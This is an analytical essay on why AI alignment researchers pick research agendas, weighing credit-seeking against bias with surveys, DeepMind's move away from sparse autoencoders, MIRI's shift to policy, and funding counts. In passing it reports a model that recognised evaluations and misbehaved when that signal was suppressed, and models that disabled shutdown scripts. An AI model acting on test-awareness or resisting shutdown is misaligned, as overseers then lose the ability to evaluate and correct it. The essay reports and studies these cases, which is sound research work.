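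The title of Azoulay and colleagues' paper refers to Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The paper reports that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. This counts against the simplest version of the bias explanation, in which scientists become more loyal to a theory as they age. The paper's own result is about everyday research, where no overwhelming evidence forces scientists to change position.

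### Scoring the evidence

The table sets the main studies against the four differences. "Both" means that either account could explain the result.

| Study | Belief and pursuit | Crowding | Change in reward | Different choices under similar rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulik and colleagues | Bias, indirectly: psychologists value the methods they use | Not tested | Not tested | Bias: traits affect opinions after controls, but weakly |
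| Foster and colleagues | Not tested | Both: most work stays close to what is known | Credit, if people gamble for prizes, but nobody recorded their motives | Not tested |
| Myers | Not tested | Credit, weakly: applicants consider their rivals | Both: money moves people, but not far or for long | Both: past work largely decides who applies |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Not tested | Little sign that outsiders only refill a gap | Both, leaning to credit: outsiders enter when a star dies | Both: collaborators and outsiders move in opposite directions |

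The column on belief and pursuit is nearly empty, although it covers the test that would best distinguish the accounts. Publication and grant records show what scientists worked on but not what they thought of the alternatives. Sulik and colleagues recorded scientists' opinions, but on broad questions rather than on the prospects of particular lines of work.

The results in the table are also on different scales, such as a correlation of 0.18 with a trait and a price of $4 million for a change of topic, so nobody can add them up to say that credit explains, for example, 60 per cent of scientists' choices. A single survey could make them comparable by measuring scientists' traits and training and also offering them hypothetical grants of different sizes for different topics.

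All four studies also leave out people who dropped out of science. Foster and colleagues counted published articles, Myers studied people who applied for grants, Sulik and colleagues wrote to published authors, and Azoulay and colleagues followed articles and awards. A young researcher who backed an unpopular theory out of conviction, failed to get a post and left would hardly appear in any of these samples. The people who remain are disproportionately those whose choices succeeded, so they may look more concerned with reward than scientists were when they started.

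## What alignment researchers say about choosing their agendas

Surveys of alignment researchers usually cover which approaches people find promising, information that career records leave out. But the surveys seldom match the answers to what each respondent works on, or include questions about why she chose it.

### Which directions look promising

AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field discuss their work (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most were under 30, and about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more.

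Respondents rated evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and interpretability as the most promising directions. They rated methods for correcting current kinds of system, for example by removing deception, next highest, followed by proposals to have AI systems do alignment research, and they rated theoretical work lowest. Most respondents thought current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the range of plausible approaches well.

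If people simply worked on what they rated highest, the few theorists would be the few people who rated theory highly. If people instead left crowded lines of work, some theorists would rate evaluations above theory. Berg and colleagues do not break the ratings down by what respondents worked on, so their results fit either explanation.

Respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues would rank the directions, although they misjudged their colleagues' opinions on several other questions, such as how soon human-level AI would arrive. This gives some support to the idea that crowding could affect choices, because researchers need to know which directions are popular in order to avoid them. They would need the same knowledge to follow the crowd, however.

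Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because researchers can make "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious progress" there. If so, the desire for credit is drawing alignment researchers to the same agendas, much as citations seem to do in biomedical chemistry. The survey didn't test this, and AE Studio has a stake in the unpopular approaches.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked for finer judgements. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them; 53 did. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents scored both from 1 to 5,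 and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the averages. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), though only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Nine of the top 15 areas concerned evaluation, detection or monitoring, so the two surveys agree on this point.

Respondents rated only areas they knew, about five each on average. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or more on both scales. We would expect this if researchers believe in their own lines of work, as Solomon's account suggests, but it is a weak test because the chemists who settle on method B in the worked example could truthfully call it promising too. Only a question about A would show that they thought A more promising. The survey was also anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people had favoured their own areas.

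The survey's definition of tractability bears on crowding because it concerns what extra money would add. If respondents thought the easy gains in crowded areas had already been made, they should have rated those areas lower for tractability. Among the top 15 areas, the three with the most ratings scored between 4.20 and 4.25 for tractability, slightly above the average of 4.12 for all 15. But the number of raters is only a rough guide to how many people work in an area, and crowded areas with poor prospects would not have reached the top 15.

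*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, which included a question about which research direction would do most to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* summarises the answers. Six people named mechanistic interpretability, and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four favoured research on governance.

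Some interviewees recommended research they were already doing. Gillian Hadfield wanted AI systems that can infer a society's real rules by watching it, and she was running experiments on whether groups of AI agents can learn to do this. Ryan Greenblatt helped to develop AI control, a set of precautions meant to work even against a system that tries to evade them, and he recommended better countermeasures of that kind. As with the psychologists, this doesn't show whether the opinion or the work came first.

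Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, put his own field in the "big if true" category. So a researcher can work on something without thinking it will probably succeed. A 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100 has a higher expected value than a 50 per cent chance of one worth 15, whether the value lies in safety or in fame. Calling a direction promising may mean that it is likely to work or that it would matter a great deal if it did. To find out whether researchers pursue what they believe in, surveyors have to ask about likelihood and importance separately, as O'Brien and colleagues came close to doing.

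### Neglected work

Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that black-box evaluations should get more work, relative to mechanistic interpretability, than they did at the time. This is a judgement about where the next person would do the most good, which can differ from which direction is best. Many alignment researchers call a problem neglected if few people work on it or little money goes to it. The term comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others. Other things being equal, a newcomer can do more good on a neglected problem.

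Neither Kitcher nor Solomon treats the wish to fill a gap as a central motive. Kitcher soon sets altruism aside for baser motives. Solomon could count the wish as a non-empirical decision vector, since it isn't a response to a theory's success. It would be an unusual one, because it favours whichever theory has too few people, whereas loyalty stays with one theory however many people it has.

If each chemist in the worked example wants somebody to find the structure of the molecule and doesn't care who, she will leave A whenever she could add more to the community's chance of success on B. Chemists will therefore keep moving past the credit-seekers' split of 72/28 until they reach the planner's 57/43. Wanting to help moves people from A to B, as wanting credit does, but it moves more of them. Someone who saw researchers leaving A for B could not tell which motive they had.

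The two motives can lead to different choices. Credit-seekers avoid long shots, but a chemist who wanted only to help might pursue one alone. If another team is certain to finish the same project next year and do it just as well, a credit-seeker loses the prize, while a helper can move to something else without regret. A larger prize for B would attract the credit-seeker but give the helper no new reason to switch. A few questions about such cases would distinguish the motives better than asking people whether they consider neglectedness, since people with either motive could honestly say yes.

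Unlike the helpers in the example, alignment researchers mostly don't know how many people work on each method. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* reports that its author looked for a regularly updated count of how many people work on each kind of intervention, and how much of their time it takes, but could not find one. The post describes such information as more needed than ever in 2026. Without a count, people have to judge crowding by what they notice, so a line of work with striking papers and active online discussion may look more crowded than it is. Salience, one of Solomon's vectors, could then affect even a purely altruistic choice.

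Helpers can also overshoot. If 40 of the 72 chemists on A noticed the imbalance and moved in the same month, the split would become 32/68 and the chance of success would fall from 0.810 to 0.769. Credit-seekers can make the same mistake, but a community that openly discusses which problems are neglected may be more prone to it, because its members see the same information.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the answers that 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave in February 2026. The organisers asked whether the community should, "on the current margin", put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from much less (−2) to much more (+2). Attendees most wanted more work on the risk that people use AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. That risk averaged +0.78, and 43 of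 the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. The risk that a misaligned AI system itself takes over, which is closer to the traditional concern of alignment research, averaged −0.14.

One respondent wrote that all the issues were extremely important, so the answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. This states the motive clearly, but it concerns how the community should use its resources, and the organisers did not ask whether anyone planned to change their own work. Low scores are also hard to interpret. When asked to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent of attendees picked technical AI safety research, which put it tenth of 14. The rest may have thought it less useful than the others, or useful but already well supplied.

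A commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had invited people with largely the same outlook, given them memos in which prominent members of the group argued for more work on human takeovers, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that this had an effect but thought it was modest, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many attendees probably answered before reading them. If the commenter is partly right, attendees agreed about what was neglected partly because respected people had told them so. Researchers who say they chose an agenda because it was neglected would then be partly following their peers.

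Answers also depended on when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. So two people who both want to help where help is scarce can make opposite choices because they disagree about the facts.

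The same problem is more serious when researchers disagree about whether an agenda can work at all. Someone who thinks agent foundations is hopeless has no reason to join it, however few people work on it. Concern for neglectedness will spread researchers only among the agendas each of them already takes seriously, which may depend on their training, friends and temperament.

### Temperament, training and mentors

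Berg and colleagues gave their respondents standard questionnaires about personality and moral values, then used a statistical program to predict each person's views on alignment from the scores. The predictions were significantly better than chance. How much a respondent valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting support for pausing or slowing AI development. Self-control was the most useful score for predicting how promising a respondent found approaches that try to control an AI system's behaviour.

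Berg and colleagues also found that people who cared less about the distant future, as measured by choices between smaller sums now and larger ones later, tended to think theory more promising. The correlation is weak, at 0.19, though that is close to the strongest that Sulik and colleagues found among psychologists. It may also be luck, since its p-value was 0.03 and comparing 40 unrelated pairs of traits and opinions would produce about one result that strong by chance. Berg and colleagues call their project exploratory. All these scores predict opinions about approaches, and whether those opinions predict what researchers choose to work on remains untested.

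Fewer than 15 per cent of the respondents had a strong taste for risk. If most alignment researchers dislike risk, a valuable agenda that is unlikely to succeed may attract no one, even when everyone agrees that it needs people.

Experts' broad views about AI seem to be associated with their reading and training. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their views fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control and, if necessary, switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The second group knew more of the concepts used in alignment research. This may be because reading about alignment changes people's minds, or because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

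Field's survey can't show how people choose between agendas, because only about 9 per cent of the respondents worked on AI safety, and most of those had taken part in a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. But 58 per cent of all respondents had either never heard of scalable oversight, one of the main agendas in AI safety, or only heard of it. A researcher who does good work on it can therefore expect little recognition from most other AI experts. Her credit has to come from a much smaller group, whose opinions will count for more.

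The best evidence on mentors concerns a narrower choice, whether to run studies with human participants. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely run them. They surveyed 93 researchers, mostly attendees of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. These researchers are choosing a method within a line of work, much as Kitcher's chemists do.

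Researchers in every discipline said they would value studies with people more than they currently practised them, so they were not simply doing what they thought best. Crowding did not explain the gap. They rated obstacles from 0 (no impact) to 4 (very strong impact), giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and effects on their careers only 0.93. One interviewee abandoned a $300,000 neuroscience study after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

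Training also mattered. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than researchers with a social-science approach did, although the two groups largely agreed about how serious the risks were. The two approaches probably did not bring equal rewards, which weakens this difference as evidence for Solomon's side. A technical researcher who interviews ten people has to persuade colleagues who may not take interviews seriously as evidence.

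Several interviewees described pressure from advisers or colleagues over what to study. One student's adviser cared about improving scores on standard tests, so the student planned to fit other interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed work with human subjects. A woman in a theoretical group avoided such work, since she thought colleagues would take it as a sign that she was there only because she was a woman.

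In all these cases somebody else influenced the researcher's work without changing her mind about its value, which suggests that a mentor's influence doesn't have to work through belief. Solomon would call this influence peer pressure or deference to authority. A credit theorist would say that advisers and colleagues decide what earns recognition, and the students responded to that. Both descriptions are accurate. If the influence works through recognition, students should change their approach soon after they get a job elsewhere, whereas if it worked only through belief, they should change slowly or not at all. Nobody has yet followed alignment researchers for long enough to find out.

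Bo and colleagues note that the people who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in studies with human participants. They may have felt more frustrated with mentors than most researchers do, which would help explain why career pressures were prominent in the interviews but minor in the survey.

People in the field often complain about deference to a few leading figures. Four of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that many people adopt the views of a small elite instead of thinking for themselves. Some respondents to AE Studio's survey described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders, according to a summary of the free-text answers that Berg and colleagues produced with a language model. In an ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize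 competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

People describe their own deference in milder terms. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people whose judgement they relied on most about when advanced AI would arrive. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Opinions about timing affect which work seems worth doing, so one influential forecast could move many people towards projects that promise quick results. Some of those who named themselves may have been deferring without noticing, since this community admires independent judgement.

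### What respondents may leave out

Rolin and Wray observed that scientists rarely report their non-empirical reasons, and alignment researchers have some cause to be guarded. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers in alignment and long-term strategy. They had also noticed giving unusually low estimates of how soon transformative AI would come when talking to people whom high ones might put off. If people adjust their forecasts to suit a listener, they may well adjust their explanations of their careers too.

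In a community that prizes helping others, researchers probably tend to overstate how far they chose neglected work in order to help, and to understate how far they wanted recognition. They may not notice the effect of a vivid early result or an admired teacher. Many researchers say that they looked for neglected problems, but this is weak evidence that it was their motive. Admissions like those of Bo's interviewees, who avoided a method because colleagues would look down on it, are stronger evidence of a concern with credit than their small number would suggest.

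The samples also limit the conclusions. Only about one in ten of those invited responded to O'Brien and Field's survey, and AE Studio's respondents volunteered after reading a forum post. Even 125 people make a small sample once they are divided by agenda. Split equally among ten agendas, they would form groups of 12 or 13. If half of such a group named a mentor as their main influence, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 22 to 78 per cent.

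Organisers of training programmes could learn more from their applicants, many of whom have not yet settled on an agenda. They could ask each applicant how likely several agendas are to succeed, how much success would be worth and how many people already work on each. A year later they could ask what the applicant works on and who supervised them. If applicants who had not picked their supervisors mostly ended up on their supervisors' agendas, whatever they had first said, that would favour Solomon's explanation. If applicants moved to agendas that they had rated as less likely to succeed but also less crowded, they would be behaving like Kitcher's chemists, and the organisers could then ask whether they cared who solved the problem.

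## How alignment agendas gained and lost researchers

Two well-known groups in alignment research have changed direction and published their reasons. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team cut back its main line of work in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that first promoted agent foundations, turned from research to policy and public communication in 2023. Their explanations can be doubted for the same reasons as survey answers. But the groups also left records of experiments, budgets and hiring, and the order of events can sometimes rule out an explanation.

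### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A neural network's internal state at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, and few of them correspond to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list, b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f measures how strongly its pattern is present. Training keeps most f's at zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept, so that a person could tell from the few patterns present whether, say, a model was planning to deceive its user.

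Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the patterns helped detect requests with harmful intent, comparing them with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns one weight for each number in the original list and adds up the weighted numbers. If the autoencoder's patterns really were concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them should have been less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used unfamiliar tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

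The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single pattern couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 patterns fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to do less research on improving autoencoders and to explore other topics, such as how a model's internals change during further training.

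Evidence was clearly a major reason for this decision, since the team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and both loyalty and training favoured continuing. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results would not have been enough without similar disappointments elsewhere. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. Kantamneni's group admitted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". The Smith and Kantamneni results are not fully independent, however, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

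The team probably gave its own data more weight than the quality of the data justified. In an online exchange with Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, one member listed several reasons for changing his mind and added that the team's own experiment was the "more emotionally salient one". The geologists Solomon describes likewise gave extra weight to rocks they had measured themselves.

Marks thought the experiment showed less about autoencoders than the team supposed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier, because the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new cases when they rely on a few sensible concepts. He added that when a method from outside interpretability does just as well, the result counts against interpretability as a whole. At first the team drew the narrower conclusion, which let its members stay in their speciality. Their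 training may have influenced them, but one member also argued in reply that simple tests of behaviour might stop being enough as models improve.

By the end of 2025 the team had given up trying to understand networks completely. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it would instead choose problems on which it could measure progress with current models. One of his examples came from Anthropic, whose standard tests had found no misbehaviour in a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was recognising the tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with that recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The signal that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders could not improve on it.

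Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's skills as a reason for choosing particular problems. Its members know how to manipulate a model's internals and investigate odd behaviour in depth, and they want to work where those skills give them an advantage. Their training had not kept them on autoencoders, but it still influenced what they worked on next. The team also considered crowding, writing that less explored subjects are more interesting, that being the first to investigate a new behaviour properly is a big advantage, and that it is much easier to have an impact on newer kinds of model than on autoencoders. A researcher seeking credit, like one of Kitcher's chemists, would give much the same reasons, and so would one who only wanted to help.

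Deference to colleagues is a less likely cause of the change, because it would have moved the team sooner. The team thanks Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, for being right about many of these points well before it was, and names nine other people who had made them earlier. Authority may have done more to bring people into the field. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* blamed the approach's dominance on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, one of its pioneers. The critic had been sceptical of interpretability for years, and so had an interest in this explanation.

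A lack of money can't explain the change, since Google paid the team's salaries whichever method it used. Google may have preferred work it could use immediately on its own models, and another commenter thought the new approach especially suited a large company's lab. Public statements probably won't settle whether Google's preference influenced the change. The researchers could also expect some credit for reporting a failure, because so many others had put work into the method.

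### MIRI's turn to policy

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a programme with much more engineering in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. After two years of looking for alternatives, MIRI prioritised an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

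MIRI says it stopped concentrating on research because its progress was slow, and took up policy because of events in 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which suggested there was less time left. In a poll that autumn, most MIRI researchers expected AI with roughly human abilities in under ten years. The public and politicians also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected, and an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

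These events are evidence about which plan might work in time, not about whether the theories of agent foundations are correct. MIRI called its new plan, policy work, very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It pursued the plan without believing it would succeed, and its motive looks more like the helper's than the credit-seeker's, since a credit-seeker tends to avoid long shots.

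The financial record supports MIRI's account. MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, the same years in which it received major donations. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, so lack of money did not end the research. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but it did not know how many of its research donors would fund communication and policy. MIRI thought the new message might be easier to raise money for because it was simpler, but it also thought the opposite was possible. Savings from its earlier work allowed it to change direction before asking donors to support the new work.

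Training should have kept MIRI in research. In a dissent attached to the strategy update, one staff member argued that research was what the institute did best in the medium to long term. MIRI changed direction partly by hiring. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), written by a new member of the communications team, describes a growing communications staff and a new group for technical work on AI policy, which had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. Because an organisation can change direction by hiring different people, its history may show much less attachment to training than its members' careers do.

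Authority mattered inside MIRI, where two people's loss of hope largely settled the question, and it probably mattered even more outside. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that approaches like agent foundations were doomed. But the programme Soares called a failure was the engineering-heavy one from 2017, and MIRI went on supporting agent foundations on a small scale. Anyone who gave up on agent foundations because of his announcement was therefore partly relying on a verdict about a different programme. The inference was not foolish, though, because MIRI also said that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and few people knew the subject better.

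In the biomedical fields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, more outsiders came in after a star scientist died. MIRI's leaders were still alive and were telling people that the work would not succeed in time. If outsiders take their cue from a field's leaders, this should have led to fewer newcomers. Nobody seems to have counted newcomers to agent foundations before and after 2020, so this is a guess.

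### Drift towards tractable problems

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on problems because they are easy. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that the easy problems are mostly the wrong ones and tries to explain how researchers came to work on them.

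His main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob both join the field after a computer science degree. Alice works on how to get an AI system to report what it really knows, finds after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets some small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him, although it is hard to tell whether his results make anyone safer.

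Researchers can become concentrated on easy problems even if none of them prefers easy work. In an invented example, 100 newcomers divide equally between an easy problem and a hard one, and each year 20 per cent of those on the easy problem give up, compared with 60 per cent of those on the hard one. After three years about 26 people are left on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one, so 89 per cent of those remaining work on the easy problem.

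Wentworth adds three other causes. First, some people glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn back to something easier, inventing their reasons afterwards. Second, AI companies adopt the views of whichever safety thinker is easiest to reconcile with building AI quickly. He presents this as a story about an imaginary chief executive and gives no evidence for it. Third, many newcomers come through university clubs linked to effective altruism. He thinks that progress on the hard problems requires roughly the technical background of a physics PhD, and that most of these newcomers lack it.

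Kitcher's chemists compete for a single prize, so his model does not predict that researchers will keep drifting toward the easy problem however crowded it becomes. Bob's funders can reward any number of people for separate small results, so crowding matters much less, as seems to be the case with citations in biomedical chemistry. The credit account can still explain the drift Wentworth describes, but only if researchers earn credit for small results along the way and little for solving the main problem.

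MIRI's history fits the selection story unusually well. Its leaders concluded, as Alice did, that they were not making enough progress on a hard problem, and the institute set up a technical governance team. It still had money, so nobody forced it to leave the problem. Autoencoder research fits only in part. DeepMind's team could keep raising its score for how accurately a few patterns reproduced a network's state, and it later complained that nobody knew what the improvements were worth. The team then compared its method with a simple rival and changed course, so selection for tangible results did not stop it from learning that those results were not very useful.

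DeepMind's team describes a bias that seems opposite to the one Wentworth describes. It says that interpretability researchers, itself included, are too fond of "fancy" and intellectually satisfying methods, and it expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented. Both descriptions could be true, since autoencoders were mathematically attractive and also steadily produced measurable results. Their disagreement is mostly about the remedy. Wentworth wants researchers who will stay with the hard problem, whereas the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether an idea is working.

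In a sharp criticism of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reviewer said that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation. Suppose that solving the hard problem is worth 100 and solving the easy one is worth 1, and that a new researcher would raise the chance of solving the hard problem by 0.01 percentage points or the easy one by 2 points. The researcher would add 0.01 in expected value on the hard problem and 0.02 on the easy one, and so should choose the easy one. Wentworth would answer that the easy problem is worth nothing, because solving it does not bring anyone closer to controlling a much more capable system. They disagree about whether small improvements add up to safety. Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had the same dispute. One complained that much of the field isn't even trying to solve misalignment, and another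 replied that almost all progress in the world comes from small steps.

The reviewer also accused Wentworth of getting some checkable facts wrong, including the technical backgrounds of people on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. If many of them do have strong backgrounds, his account of recruitment is much weaker, but the selection story doesn't depend on it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a similar complaint about DeepMind's new approach. It argues that if researchers must beat simple methods on a measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever passed that test, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team accepts this danger and advises researchers to keep asking how their task differs from their real goal, but nobody knows yet whether that is enough.

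### Headcounts and funding

The best available counts come from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series. Its compilers sorted a year's papers and forum posts by agenda. They warn that they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. The table shows their figures for some agendas.

| Agenda | Papers listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
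|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth's own agenda) | 10 | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |

The review lists 202 papers across all the agendas that study models' internals and 65 across all the theoretical ones. This is the imbalance that Wentworth describes, though the counts don't show whether it is a mistake. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a theorist may publish less often than someone who runs experiments.

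Autoencoders had the most papers of any approach to studying models' internals in the same year that one of the leading teams cut back its work on them. Most of these papers were probably under way before the team announced its negative results, so the count doesn't show that other researchers ignored those results. If the number of papers is still high in the 2026 edition, after a year in which everyone could read the results, attachment to a familiar method will be a more likely explanation than researchers not knowing about the results.

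Interpretability seems to have grown after a large funder took an interest in it. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. In 2021, near the start of that growth, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in four areas of alignment, including interpretability. So most interpretability researchers, though not the pioneers, joined after this money was offered. That order fits the credit account but is weak evidence for it, because the same early results may have impressed both the funder and the newcomers.

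In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. One area was finding the features that a network represents, the problem autoencoders address. DeepMind's team announced its cutback the following month. Like MIRI, it left a line of work that could still get funding, although neither group depended on this call. In these cases money came before most of the growth and did not stop the leaders from leaving. Two departures are too few to show a pattern, and both groups were unusually secure, whereas a student on a one-year grant might have had to continue.

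### Solomon's conditions applied to alignment

Solomon's first condition is that scientists should pursue only theories with some empirical success. Whether an alignment agenda meets it depends on what the agenda is supposed to explain or control. Interpretability meets it if the aim is to explain or control the behaviour of present AI systems. Even autoencoders have helped researchers find signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing, and uncover a goal that other researchers had trained into a model. If the aim is to control systems much more capable than people, no agenda can show a success because those systems do not yet exist, so the condition would forbid all alignment research.

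Solomon would presumably choose the first reading. But her condition then favours agendas that study present systems, and Wentworth thinks the field already favours those too much. The condition also gives no weight to promise, even though an alignment agenda is partly a bet on what will work later.

By Solomon's standards, Wentworth's drift would be bad if the influences behind it had nothing to do with success and all pointed the same way. But Bob's small results may themselves be successes, and her second condition allows them to attract people in proportion to that success. Autoencoders show how a field could break that rule. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation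 in the data. A researcher who looked only at the second figure would have greatly overestimated the method's success.

Solomon's norm is reasonable in the case of autoencoders. The method has had some successes, mostly in discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but fewer than the amount of work on it would suggest, so the norm implies that some researchers should continue working on it and others should leave. Smith and colleagues also concluded that the field was probably over-invested in autoencoders, though they were not useless. They reached this conclusion by comparing the method with simpler ones, and did not need Solomon's theory.

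Agent foundations is harder to judge because people dispute whether it has any successes. Its supporters might point to the old argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In some tests, models have disabled a script that would have shut them down. DeepMind researchers investigated one such case, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems. From the model's written reasoning, they concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. That case no longer supports the argument, though others may.

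Solomon's third condition requires each theory to have the same number of non-empirical vectors. The following tally for agent foundations is only an illustration and has all the weaknesses of her count for theories of smell.

| Influence | Direction |
|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders lost hope, and others deferred to them | Against |
| Funders prefer work with visible results | Against |
| Few newcomers have the mathematical training | Against |
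| AI companies prefer views that let them continue building | Against |
| The work appeals to people with a taste for physics and mathematics | For |
| Its supporters have a conference and a community of their own | For |

The tally is four to two against agent foundations, and the evidence for three of the four negative entries comes from Wentworth, who sympathises with the agenda. A funder who accepted the tally could balance it by adding two sources of support, such as a prize and a set of fellowships for physicists. But under Solomon's first condition, an agenda with no success should have no researchers. Whether a funder following her norm should add that support or abandon agent foundations therefore depends on whether the agenda has had any success, which the two sides dispute.

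Kitcher's approach does not require past results, but it does require agreement about each method's chances of success, which alignment researchers lack. A funder could make some progress by asking supporters of agent foundations for a prediction about current models that does not follow from other agendas, then paying a sceptical team to test it.
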